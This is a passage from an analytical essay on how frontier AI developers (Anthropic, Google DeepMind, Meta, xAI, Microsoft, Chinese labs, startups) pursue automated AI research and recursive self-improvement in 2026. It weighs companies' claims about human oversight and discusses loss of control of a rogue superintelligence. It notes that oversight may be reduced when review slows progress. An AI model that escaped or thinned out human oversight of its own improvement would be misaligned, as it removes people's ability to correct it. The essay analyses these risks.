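Anthropic says the automation of research is happening and expects it to continue. When it launched its institute, it called it a core conviction that AI development is accelerating and that improvements compound. In January 2026 Amodei estimated that AI might be only one or two years away from autonomously building its next generation. That would be before OpenAI's deadline of March 2028, but Anthropic has not committed to Amodei's timeline.

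Since then the company's leaders have increasingly described full RSI as something to prevent. In September Amodei wrote that RSI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full RSI but rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

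Because of Kaplan's last three words, a company could let AI do nearly all of its research and still meet this standard if people oversaw the process. OpenAI's target for 2028 is also a system under human supervision, and OpenAI also says it doesn't know how to reach full RSI safely. The two companies differ clearly in whether they treat an automated researcher as a goal with a deadline, but much less in what they say they want to avoid.

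Under its first voluntary limit, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the limit so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. The limit covers only the new model, so Anthropic can keep using the previous one for the same research in the meantime.

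### Are the disclosures marketing?

Anthropic benefits commercially when its figures make Claude look capable. A software company that reads that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code has a reason to buy Claude Code, and an investor who believes that Claude will soon build its own successors has a reason to buy shares. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time and planned to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. The company had filed its prospectus by late October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

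Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, and replies that it has always spent a substantial part of its effort on studying risks and informing the public about them. The disclosures themselves are a better defence, because they include facts that an advertisement would not normally mention, such as that the models lost about 80% of the time when the researcher's choice was strong, and that the eightfold figure is too high. The August report even revealed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's automatic filters against misuse. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but came to value them because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

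A commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, called Anthropic "absolutely right" to issue its June warning but argued that the company had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling such a technology.

Candour can also be good for business. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond to them too. The company can therefore be sincere and still benefit, and outsiders have no good way to tell sincerity from self-interest. Karpf's argument is about who should set the pace of AI development, so it doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. A company with this much at stake is a poor choice for that role even if all its numbers are right.

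The more serious problem for judging the numbers is that Anthropic decides which of them outsiders can see. It gave METR unusual access for an outside assessment in the autumn, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern for a company worried about a race, though a company trying to win the race could conveniently give the same reason.

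## Where does Google DeepMind stand?

Google DeepMind, the lab that builds Gemini, gave two accounts of its automated research within seven weeks that seem to conflict. In a safety report in October 2026, Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to advances in recursive self-improvement.

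Kavukcuoglu was fairly new to the job, having replaced the lab's co-founder Demis Hassabis in August, Faisal reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). He is also Google's chief AI architect and oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the teams that turn both into products, according to 羅's *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026).

### What Google found in October

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers research automation in its chapter on loss of control, separately from misuse by criminals or hostile states. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". These October findings concern the period up to the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, the first model in the Gemini 4 family.

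The first finding does not rule out that AI speeds up Google's research. "End-to-end" presumably means the whole path from an idea to a finished model, so single steps may have become much faster. "Significant" also allows some overall acceleration, if it is too small to matter or to distinguish from normal variation in the pace of research.

The same report's coding figures look much more dramatic. AI produced more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

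If the 91% and the 88% describe the same set of changes, then at least 79% of all changes had both heavy AI input and repeated human involvement. So for the typical change at Google in September, an AI wrote most of the code while a person kept correcting or redirecting it. At most about one change in eight went through without repeated human involvement.

Amdahl's law implies that writing so much code with AI won't necessarily make research as a whole noticeably faster. In 2025, for example, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%.

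Anthropic's experience suggests that the share of code written by AI is weak evidence either way of how much AI speeds up research. Claude wrote a similar share of Anthropic's code in May, and by August Anthropic was describing its research as significantly faster. The two companies' agents may differ in how well they do tasks other than coding, or the companies may have set different standards for "significant".

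### What Kavukcuoglu said in November

The November claim is harder to pin down because its key phrase, "recursive self-improvement", comes from the newspaper's summary. Faisal points out that the interview has no direct quotation in which Kavukcuoglu uses it. The interview also gives no figure for how much the technique helped. People still claimed online that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal cites a fact-check that compared eight such viral claims with the newspaper's text and found that only three held up.

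Press accounts of the interview define recursive self-improvement loosely. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) applies the term to any technique that lets AI systems help improve later versions of themselves. 羅 gives writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results as examples. By this definition, Google had already reported recursive self-improvement in October, when it wrote that some components of AI R&D were being automated.

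Google is releasing models faster, although the pace depends on the start date used. 商傳媒 reported in *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) that Google unveiled Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November. That is four models in seven weeks. Faisal counts five weeks, starting from 13 October, when Google published its post on Argon's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

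However, the release schedule is poor evidence about the speed of the underlying research, because the four models were versions of one family rather than successive generations. Carbon is for difficult problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon balances ability and cost. A company can release versions like these in quick succession to offer more choice, or because a new manager wants to ship sooner. Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of Gemini only weeks before the releases began.

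The gains in capability are better evidence, but they were also disputed. The day after Argon's launch, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) described a report that the model did worse in real use than its impressive benchmark scores suggested. Google defended the model. Later versions seem to have done well with customers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, spending on Google's models passed spending on OpenAI's after Neon came out. OpenRouter's customers are only one part of the market, and they choose models partly on price, so their spending is weak evidence of how Google made the improvements.

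### Can both accounts be true?

Something may have changed between the two dates. AI took over a great deal of Google's coding between April and September, but faster coding can take several months to show up in a finished model, so Google could have looked in October for an acceleration just before it became visible. Argon may also have been a better research assistant than earlier models, in which case some of the benefit would have gone to Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

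But the dates make a large change unlikely. Carbon came out 15 days after Google's safety post on Argon, and Neon 36 days after, so Google must have done much of the work on both models before or during the period the October report covers. If AI was already a major factor in that work, either it had not yet made the whole process significantly faster, or Google's assessment missed the speedup.

A fuller explanation is that Google's October finding is about the pace of research from start to finish, while the November claim is about whether AI helped to build the models. AI can contribute a lot to a model without making it arrive much sooner, for example if agents write the code in a day instead of a week but the experiment then has to wait for chips. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) already separates these ideas, treating the acceleration of AI research and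 its automation as two different capabilities.

This doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because Kavukcuoglu reportedly credited AI with the faster launch schedule as well as the better models. His claim fits the October finding only if AI helped mainly with the last steps before a launch, such as debugging and tuning a new version, or if it sped up the work overall but only slightly. Both explanations are plausible, but neither would justify the more excited headlines.

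The two statements also had different audiences, and each audience gave Google a reason to lean the way it did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties certain levels of research ability to stronger safeguards, so a finding of significant acceleration would have been inconvenient in a safety report. Investors want to know what they are getting for their money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and its market value fell by about half a trillion dollars in a single day in October over worries about that spending. An executive three months into the job has a strong reason to tell a financial newspaper that the investment is making the models better.

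The audience probably affected the emphasis of DeepMind's statements more than their substance. In November, Kavukcuoglu claimed only that AI was helping. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Kavukcuoglu acknowledged on DeepMind's own podcast, ten days before the interview appeared, that the lab was still far from a complete loop in which a system develops successive generations without people. That is consistent with the October report.

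Most likely, AI now does a large part of the detailed work on Gemini, this had at most a modest effect on the overall pace up to September, and the *Financial Times* used a dramatic term for it. Google's next safety report should provide a test. If Google applies the same standard to the last months of 2026 and again finds no significant acceleration, the November claim was mostly about releases. If it does find one, a real acceleration arrived quickly, just after the October report.

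### Agents with a compute budget

Kavukcuoglu said on the podcast that AI agents already control part of the computing power DeepMind uses to develop the next generations of Gemini, and that they use it to run experiments. Google did not disclose how large a part.

This differs from the quantity OpenAI reported in July, when it said that the share of its research compute running AI coding work had grown a hundredfold. OpenAI's figure measures the compute used to run the agents, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about the compute that agents can use for experiments. An agent could take little compute to run and still control a very large amount for experiments, or the reverse.

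Control over experiments matters because chips are scarce, so running one experiment usually means not running another. An agent that makes these choices has moved some way from engineering towards research judgment. But "control" could mean quite different things. A researcher might choose a question and let an agent use a fixed amount of computing power to test variations of one setting, which is close to the automatic tuning that machine learning engineers have used for years. Or the agent might also choose the questions and drop lines of research it considers unpromising. In Faisal's account of the podcast, people still decide the direction, which suggests something closer to the first arrangement.

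The size of the share would help to tell them apart. A lab might give agents 1% of its experimental compute as a trial and lose little if they wasted all of it. It probably wouldn't give them 30% unless their experiments were about as useful as its staff's. This figure, published every few months, would be a better measure of trust in AI research judgment than the share of code that AI writes, because a lab that gives chips to a bad experimenter loses compute it could have used for better experiments.

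### Oversight and the frontier

Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that Google would never completely give up human oversight of the process, citing the danger of losing control of a rogue superintelligence. Radar Digital reports a slightly weaker commitment, that the company "does not intend" to do so. Even under the stronger version, Google could give up most oversight, as long as it did not give it up "completely". Like the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI, it does not specify how much of the work a person must understand.

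In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" and said he was "100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier". The two commitments can coexist while oversight takes little time or effort, but they conflict if reviewing the agents' work becomes the slowest step, since a lab could then speed up by reviewing less. Google's 88% figure suggests that human attention is already a large part of what each code change requires. Taken literally, "priority zero" puts the frontier ahead of everything else, although it would be unfair to infer a company's safety policy from one phrase in an interview.

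Google's stated long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work, though Google has not settled on an exact definition. A November essay from the DeepMind Institute treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as one of four routes beyond human-level AI, so on this view Google could go beyond that level without RSI. OpenAI's Pachocki gives RSI a more central role, calling research towards it the only way to remain at the frontier. These positions differ less than they appear to, because even if there are four routes, a company that takes a slower one can still fall behind a competitor on the fastest.

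### What Google has that its rivals lack

Google designs its own AI chips, builds its own data centres and puts its models into products it already sells. Kavukcuoglu argues that this combination helps the lab compete. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on other companies for chips and data centres, and on investors to pay for them. Alphabet can pay for much of its research from advertising and other businesses that existed long before Gemini.

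Google's chips may matter most for automated research. If agents can propose more experiments than a lab has the compute to run, a lab with more compute gets more out of the same agents. Google could in principle have weaker research agents than a rival and still make faster progress. It could also give agents more compute for experiments without taking chips from its human researchers.

Google cannot use all of that compute for research, because its many products also need chips, and a popular model needs more of them. Kavukcuoglu said that Neon had set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Commercial success therefore brings in money for future research but leaves fewer chips for current experiments.

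Google's advertising revenue lets it be more patient than a company that has to raise money from investors every year. It could wait for a safer method, or keep more people in the process, without running out of cash. But October's fall in Alphabet's share price shows that this freedom is limited, since shareholders can object to the spending long before the company has trouble paying for it.

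## What are Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Chinese developers and new startups doing?

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also pays for its AI research with advertising revenue. In a July 2025 letter about the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Futurism noted that he declined to give specifics, which made it hard to tell how much progress he meant. OpenAI announced its plan for an automated intern three months after the letter.

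Fortune (2025) reported that the new lab's goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Zuckerberg still described the goal in those words on 21 October 2026, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, but he had stopped mentioning the glimpses to investors. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, was largely about AI, but nobody on it mentioned recursive self-improvement. Meta also didn't give a figure for how much of its AI research its models do. In January Zuckerberg had predicted a "major AI acceleration" for 2026, but Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, attributed this to Meta trying to catch up after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

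In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) sort the meanings of "self-improvement" by what a system can change. Ordinary training changes only a model's weights, the numbers inside the network. A model that writes its own practice problems also changes its training data, and one that grades its own answers changes its objective. Both techniques are now standard at frontier developers. Other systems modify their own architecture or code. Only RSI changes all of these, and Weston and Foerster call it a "currently theoretical vision". Their last category is rhetorical use, such as in "media or industry narratives".

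Zuckerberg's glimpses could belong in almost any of these categories. I doubt they were a breakthrough, because he was recruiting researchers at the time and would have had good reason to describe anything more impressive than the standard techniques.

 The likeliest reading is therefore one of the standard techniques, although companies also keep their best methods secret.

### The case for keeping people in the research

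Weston and Foerster, of Meta's fundamental research lab FAIR, spend most of their December 2025 paper arguing that autonomous self-improvement is the wrong goal because it is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They propose "co-improvement" instead. Developers would train AI specifically to do research *with* people, including choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, and would build benchmarks for how well it collaborates.

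They argue that people and AI working together would speed up research because each is currently good at different things. They point to past advances that combined new data with a new method, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and AlexNet, the neural network trained on it. Researchers found such combinations only after many dead ends, so AI help with the search should bring the next one sooner.

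This supports using AI in research, which none of these companies disputes. It doesn't show that a person working with an agent does better than an agent working alone. Anthropic's "next step" test is better evidence for that, since Claude seldom improved on a step the researcher had already chosen well. But that result covers early-2026 models, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. Once people delay research more than they help it, safety is the only argument left for keeping them involved.

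The safety argument is that people who take part in every step have more chances to notice and correct a badly specified goal. Weston and Foerster accept that success would still produce a system able to improve itself. They disagree with advocates of self-improvement about how to get there and who should understand the process.

The disagreement would affect what a developer measures. OpenAI tracks the share of tasks that its agents finish without human intervention, so every intervention counts against the agent. A developer that took co-improvement seriously would measure whether people and agents produced better results together, and might welcome frequent intervention.

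It is unclear how far Meta follows its own researchers. Dawn Song, its new head of AI research, said in June 2026 that "the goal is not to replace humans" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that superintelligence would contribute most through "invention, not automation", a vision that Mion (2026) covered on 10 August in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Less than three weeks later, *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that he had planned to replace employees with AI agents and that the plan failed when Meta tried to carry it out. If so, the agents' limitations may have protected human jobs at Meta more than any philosophy did.

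### Where Meta's agents work

The closest thing to automated AI research that Meta described in July was in its recommendation systems, the models that choose which posts and ads people see. Susan Li, the finance chief, said agents built on language models were testing changes to these systems. She also said the number of launches from Meta's "ranking agents" had grown during the half-year, but did not say how many launches there were.

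A ranking model is an AI system, so using agents to improve one is literally AI R&D automation. But a better ranking model does not make those agents more capable. It brings in advertising revenue, which can buy chips for training better agents, and that feedback loop is much slower than one in which a research agent improves its successor directly.

Li also listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons Meta's expenses had risen 55% in a year, so Meta was paying other companies substantial sums to run their models. It isn't clear from the call what Meta used the models for, but coding is an obvious possibility. If Meta does use them for coding, a rival's better coding agent also speeds up Meta, and the two companies' rates of automation are less independent than their separate strategies suggest. Zuckerberg said Meta was building its own coding and productivity tools, partly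 so that they would fit its needs.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the 12 October announcement of its first frontier model, presents the model mainly as a personal and professional agent. It attributes the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model, which is a conventional explanation. But Meta also trained Muse Wonder on long-running tasks and tested it on long software projects. An agent that can repeatedly test and revise a large program without breaking it has much of the ability needed to run experiments. Meta could therefore end up with a capable research agent while trying to build a consumer product.

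Meta has less commercial need than OpenAI or Anthropic to be first. Li told investors that its billions of users should make its AI products valuable "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", although being at the frontier would open new markets. This makes it easier for Meta to forgo full RSI, but doesn't commit it to doing so. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control as well as chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated an earlier model's remaining risks in all these areas as acceptable.

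### xAI: a call to slow down and a date for going faster

Elon Musk has been much more open than Zuckerberg about wanting AI to build AI. In March 2026 he said of Grok, the model made by his company xAI, that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" and that each model was built by the one before it. He added that the process was not yet fully automated but might be by the end of 2026, and would be in 2027 at the latest, the Associated Press reported.

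Even the later date comes before OpenAI's deadline for an automated researcher, which people would still supervise.

Musk's remark that each model builds the next is weaker evidence than it sounds. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the same news agency that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. If that is all Musk meant, his remark is true of every frontier developer. His reported remarks include no usage data, success rates or share of research led by AI, so outsiders can't compare xAI's progress with the figures from OpenAI or Anthropic. They are also nine months old, and the earlier of the two dates is weeks away.

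cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Musk among the industry figures who called for slower frontier development in September, but the only view it attributes to him is a long-standing one that powerful AI needs regulation. It reports that Anthropic offered to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees so they could watch its training and development, and that OpenAI said it would support similar reviews.

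A month earlier Musk had argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found his reason impossible to understand. The two positions are still compatible, since someone may want a rule that slows everybody down and also want to be ahead while there is no such rule. cnBeta also reports a less charitable explanation from critics of the large developers, who suspect them of wanting regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. Either way, Musk's support for a general slowdown is poor evidence that xAI would slow down alone.

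### Does Microsoft's code restrict automated research?

Microsoft describes its aim in almost the opposite terms. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in a 2025 essay that the company wanted "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and stay within limits. He rejected "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Microsoft's September 2026 draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models ranks human control above capability and autonomy.

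That ranking does very little to limit automated research. It determines what a model should give up when two aims conflict. An agent that writes training code, runs permitted experiments and stops when a person tells it to may never face such a conflict. Microsoft could give agents like this most of the work of building its next model without violating the ranking.

The ranking would matter if agents could work faster without human approval. Its effect would then depend on what counts as control. A person who can switch off a thousand agents has control in one sense, but may not know what the agents are changing in the next model. To restrict automated research itself, a code would need a more specific rule, such as a limit on how many changes to a training run can go ahead before a person has understood them.

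So the draft is compatible with a great deal of AI R&D automation, but probably not with full RSI. Microsoft is therefore closer to Anthropic and OpenAI than its language suggests, since both also say that people should stay in control. Microsoft is more distinctive in presenting limited autonomy as a feature of the product it wants to build. Having sold that to customers, it would at least be embarrassed to announce that nobody was supervising its research.

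### Chinese developers

The Chinese developer Zhipu published an account in September 2026 of AI improving its own production systems. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has publicly described comparable work.

Systems already in production are a natural place to start because the results are easy to measure. An agent can change a program, test whether it runs faster or costs less, and keep the change if it does. This work belongs to the lower levels of AI research, which are engineering and experiments, where Google's AlphaEvolve also succeeded. But a large improvement to one component can have little effect overall. AlphaEvolve made one component much faster, and this barely shortened Gemini's training.

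Such savings may still be worth more in China than in the United States. US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips, so a program that serves the same users with fewer chips leaves more for research. This gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to automate the search for efficiency. But the shortage also limits how much other research they can automate, because research agents need chips both to run and to carry out experiments.

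DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released the weights of many of their models, so that anyone can download and run them, and have often published papers on how they trained them. This kind of openness reveals a lot about a model and very little about the automation of research. A paper can describe a training method in full without recording whether a researcher or an agent thought of it, or how many people it took to find it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights secret but publish figures on their agents' work. It would be a mistake to treat either kind of disclosure as a substitute for the other. (Chinese developers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and that requires no automated researcher at all.)

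### Startups with self-improvement as the goal

The large companies treat automated research as a way to build better products. Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil are startups founded to build self-improving AI. The Japanese developer Sakana AI has launched an "RSI Lab" for the same purpose, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It also quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that startups focused on this trend had received the latest very large seed rounds, the first investments in a new company.

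Sakana was interested in automating research before it became fashionable. In 2024 its researchers and outside colleagues published *The AI Scientist*, which described a system meant to take a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. Jakob Foerster, one of the co-authors, joined Weston a year later in arguing for co-improvement. In their paper, they say they want AI to raise the quality of research, whereas such end-to-end systems mainly speed up the production of papers. Foerster's involvement in both projects makes this criticism more interesting, but it doesn't prove that full automation has failed.

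A startup of this kind has one advantage over Google or Meta: it has few customers to serve, so it can use nearly all of its chips for research. It is also less free to abandon automated research. Meta could do so and still sell advertising, but a company that raised its money to build self-improving AI has little else to offer its investors.

Some people at young companies, however, want developers to be able to slow down. Jack Clark, co-author of Anthropic's June essay, reports on a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. People from Meta and two newer developers, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, signed it, including Safe Superintelligence's chief executive. Signing it is easier than promising to slow down, because it only asks for the means to do so.

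The main obstacle for the startups is compute. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, cited "data and compute bottlenecks" as a reason to doubt that RSI is close, and these bottlenecks are worst for small companies. Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, or about $340 million a day. A startup that raised $1 billion and spent all of it on chips and buildings would match about three days of Meta's spending. Meta expects to invest $130–145 billion in 2026, and Li said it was still short of computing capacity.

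The earlier illustration, in which research effort depends equally on thinking and on compute for experiments, gives a rough idea of the disadvantage. A startup with a hundredth of a large rival's experimental compute would have a tenth of the rival's research effort if it could run just as many equally good agents. But agents need chips too, so the startup couldn't run as many, and its research effort would be even lower.

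Meta, Microsoft and xAI have data centres large enough for frontier training, so if any of them changed its aims, it could matter within months. Alibaba, with its large cloud business, is better placed than most Chinese developers. The startups are more likely to matter through a single idea. A better way to train research agents might prove useful on small models, which a startup can afford. A company with a gigawatt of computing power could then copy the method, or buy the startup, and apply the method at full scale.

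## What do hiring and published research show?

A large company that wants a startup's idea can also hire the people who had it. Several prominent researchers changed jobs in 2026 to work on automated AI research. These moves are worth comparing with what the companies say about themselves, because an executive can mention recursive self-improvement in an interview without committing any resources to it, while putting a well-known researcher in charge of it requires a large salary, a team's time, and chips that other teams wanted.

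This evidence can mislead too. A job advertisement costs almost nothing, and a company may post one to impress investors or to see who applies. It may hire a prominent researcher mainly to keep that person away from a competitor. Published research is a biased sample, because developers have the most reason to withhold the results that would most help someone build a better model.

### Who moved in 2026

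OpenAI made the most relevant hire. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement. Appointing a leader for this work is a firmer commitment than calling the automated researcher a "North Star". Weng was OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety until 2024, which fits the company's claim that it wants automated research partly for alignment. But OpenAI could have hired her just because she knows how to run a large research group.

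The Information reported that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, from Google DeepMind in June. Shazeer had also left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. Less than a week after that report, Kahn (2026) described in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* how departures from the lab were raising doubts about its ability to stay at the forefront.

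OpenAI hired Shazeer 21 months before its deadline for an automated AI researcher. The hire is only indirect evidence about automation, since his best-known work is on model design, but a company that was sure AI would soon supply its research ideas would have less reason to compete for people who have them. OpenAI may expect human ideas to stay valuable after 2028, or it may think 21 months of Shazeer's ideas are worth the price.

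Other researchers went to startups. Brandom (2026), *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, reports that Recursive Superintelligence, one of the companies founded to build self-improving AI, came out of secrecy in May with $650 million. Its founder, Richard Socher, worked on ImageNet, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has joined him. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left Google after 27 years there to start Discovery Loop with three former colleagues. They want to automate the whole process of scientific research, and Axios reports that they will first use their system to improve their own AI architectures.

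Google lost Dean, but it is backing Discovery Loop with money and computing power, so it will benefit if his approach works. The computing power is the more interesting contribution because Google is short of chips for its own products. This arrangement lets Google support a more ambitious attempt at automated research without reorganising its own lab around it, whereas OpenAI is making the attempt in-house. Even so, Google's own agents run experiments for Gemini.

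All these moves made the news because the people were already famous, so the sample contains many founders and very few of the engineers who would build an automated researcher. It also leaves out everyone who changed teams within a company. A developer could staff a large project with its own people without any press coverage, so we can infer almost nothing about how hard Anthropic or Meta is trying to automate research from the lack of a famous hire at either company in this sample.

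Job advertisements would cover more ordinary posts. The duties they list would be the most useful part, because a company that wants people to build research agents is in a different position from one that wants people to check the agents' results. Even then, the number of advertisements is a poor measure of the number of jobs, because companies can fill ten posts from one advertisement or leave an advertisement up after they stop hiring.

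### Will automation shrink research teams?

Higher productivity can raise or lower the number of researchers a company employs. A company with a fixed amount of research to do needs fewer people when each of them gets more done. Frontier developers don't have a fixed amount to do, so if a researcher with agents produces twice as much, hiring another one becomes a better investment, at least until the company runs short of chips for experiments.

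Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. Anthropic could then do the same work with a tenth of its staff, or keep its staff and do ten times the work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each frontier developer's "effective" workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, but nearly all of that growth is in AI agents. The forecast could therefore come true whether the number of human researchers rises, falls or stays the same.

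One anecdote suggests that OpenAI was still interested in hiring junior researchers in July, when one of its own researchers said GPT-5.6 was better at AI research than most human interns. The Information reported the remark from a machine learning conference in Seoul, where OpenAI's booth had a constant line of young AI PhDs. Companies run these booths largely to recruit.

That would make sense even if the claim about interns is true, because an intern may become a senior researcher in five years, and a company that hires no juniors will eventually have nobody to supervise its agents. Still, if AI is replacing researchers, junior hiring should fall first, because the agents are best at engineering and running experiments. A drop in junior hiring while senior hiring continued would be much better evidence of replacement than a change in total headcount, which also depends on whether the company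 is short of money.

### AlphaEvolve and the automatic scorer

Published research shows more directly what the agents can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known early example of AI improving the systems used to build AI. A person gives it a working program and a second program that scores versions of the first. Gemini suggests changes, the scorer tests them, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. The system doesn't need good research taste, because the scorer filters out bad suggestions.

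This method also fits the software that runs a data centre, because a simulation can score a scheduling rule in seconds. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. According to an estimate on the blog Live in the Future, this saves Google $1 billion to $1.4 billion in hardware. The estimate depends on a guess that Google's machines are worth $150–200 billion, but even a fraction of the saving would pay for many agents.

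The saving is tiny as a step towards self-improvement. If research effort depends equally on thinking and compute, as in the earlier illustration, 0.7% more compute raises it by only about 0.35%. A saving like this can be worth a billion dollars without visibly affecting the pace of AI progress. Google would need many such improvements to speed up research substantially, and each can be made only once.

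In May 2026, DeepMind published a review of AlphaEvolve's first year, which covered uses very different from scheduling. The newsletter Ninzaverse wrote that a later Google system, ScientistTwo, "built a better algorithm, then used its own results to keep improving it". AlphaEvolve also builds on its own results, so this description alone doesn't establish a new kind of ability. A system that could decide what to improve and how to score it would be a bigger change.

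The basic method is public. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released an open-source project called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improves. It can try about a hundred edits overnight on a single GPU.

Testing for only five minutes is also the method's main weakness. A change that makes a small model learn faster at the start may do nothing for a large model that trains for weeks, and the agent can't tell. Large developers can run longer tests on larger models. Their advantages over a hobbyist are therefore more compute, stronger agents, and knowledge of which short tests on small models predict results for large ones. Companies have good reason to keep that knowledge about tests private.

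### Anthropic's April experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic had its agents work on the less structured problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. OpenAI researchers had published work on this question in 2023 because people may face a similar problem in supervising AI that knows more than they do. The simplest approach is to train the strong model on the weak model's answers. The strong model may then copy the weak one's mistakes, or it may infer the intended task and outperform the weak one.

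The experiment needs two reference points. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the properly trained strong model gets 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

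Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97%, using 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and tried again. In the example, the people would have raised the strong model's score from 60% to 64.6%, and the agents would have raised it to 79.4%.

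The agents had ten times as much working time as the two people, who had 80 hours between them if each worked a 40-hour week. Per hour, the people recovered more of the gap, about 0.29 percentage points against 0.12. That comparison is unfair to the agents, since the last part of a gap is normally the hardest to close, but it does show that the agents won by doing far more work rather than by working faster. This may not matter to Anthropic, because the agents' compute cost $22.50 an hour and it can run more agents much more easily than it can find more alignment researchers.

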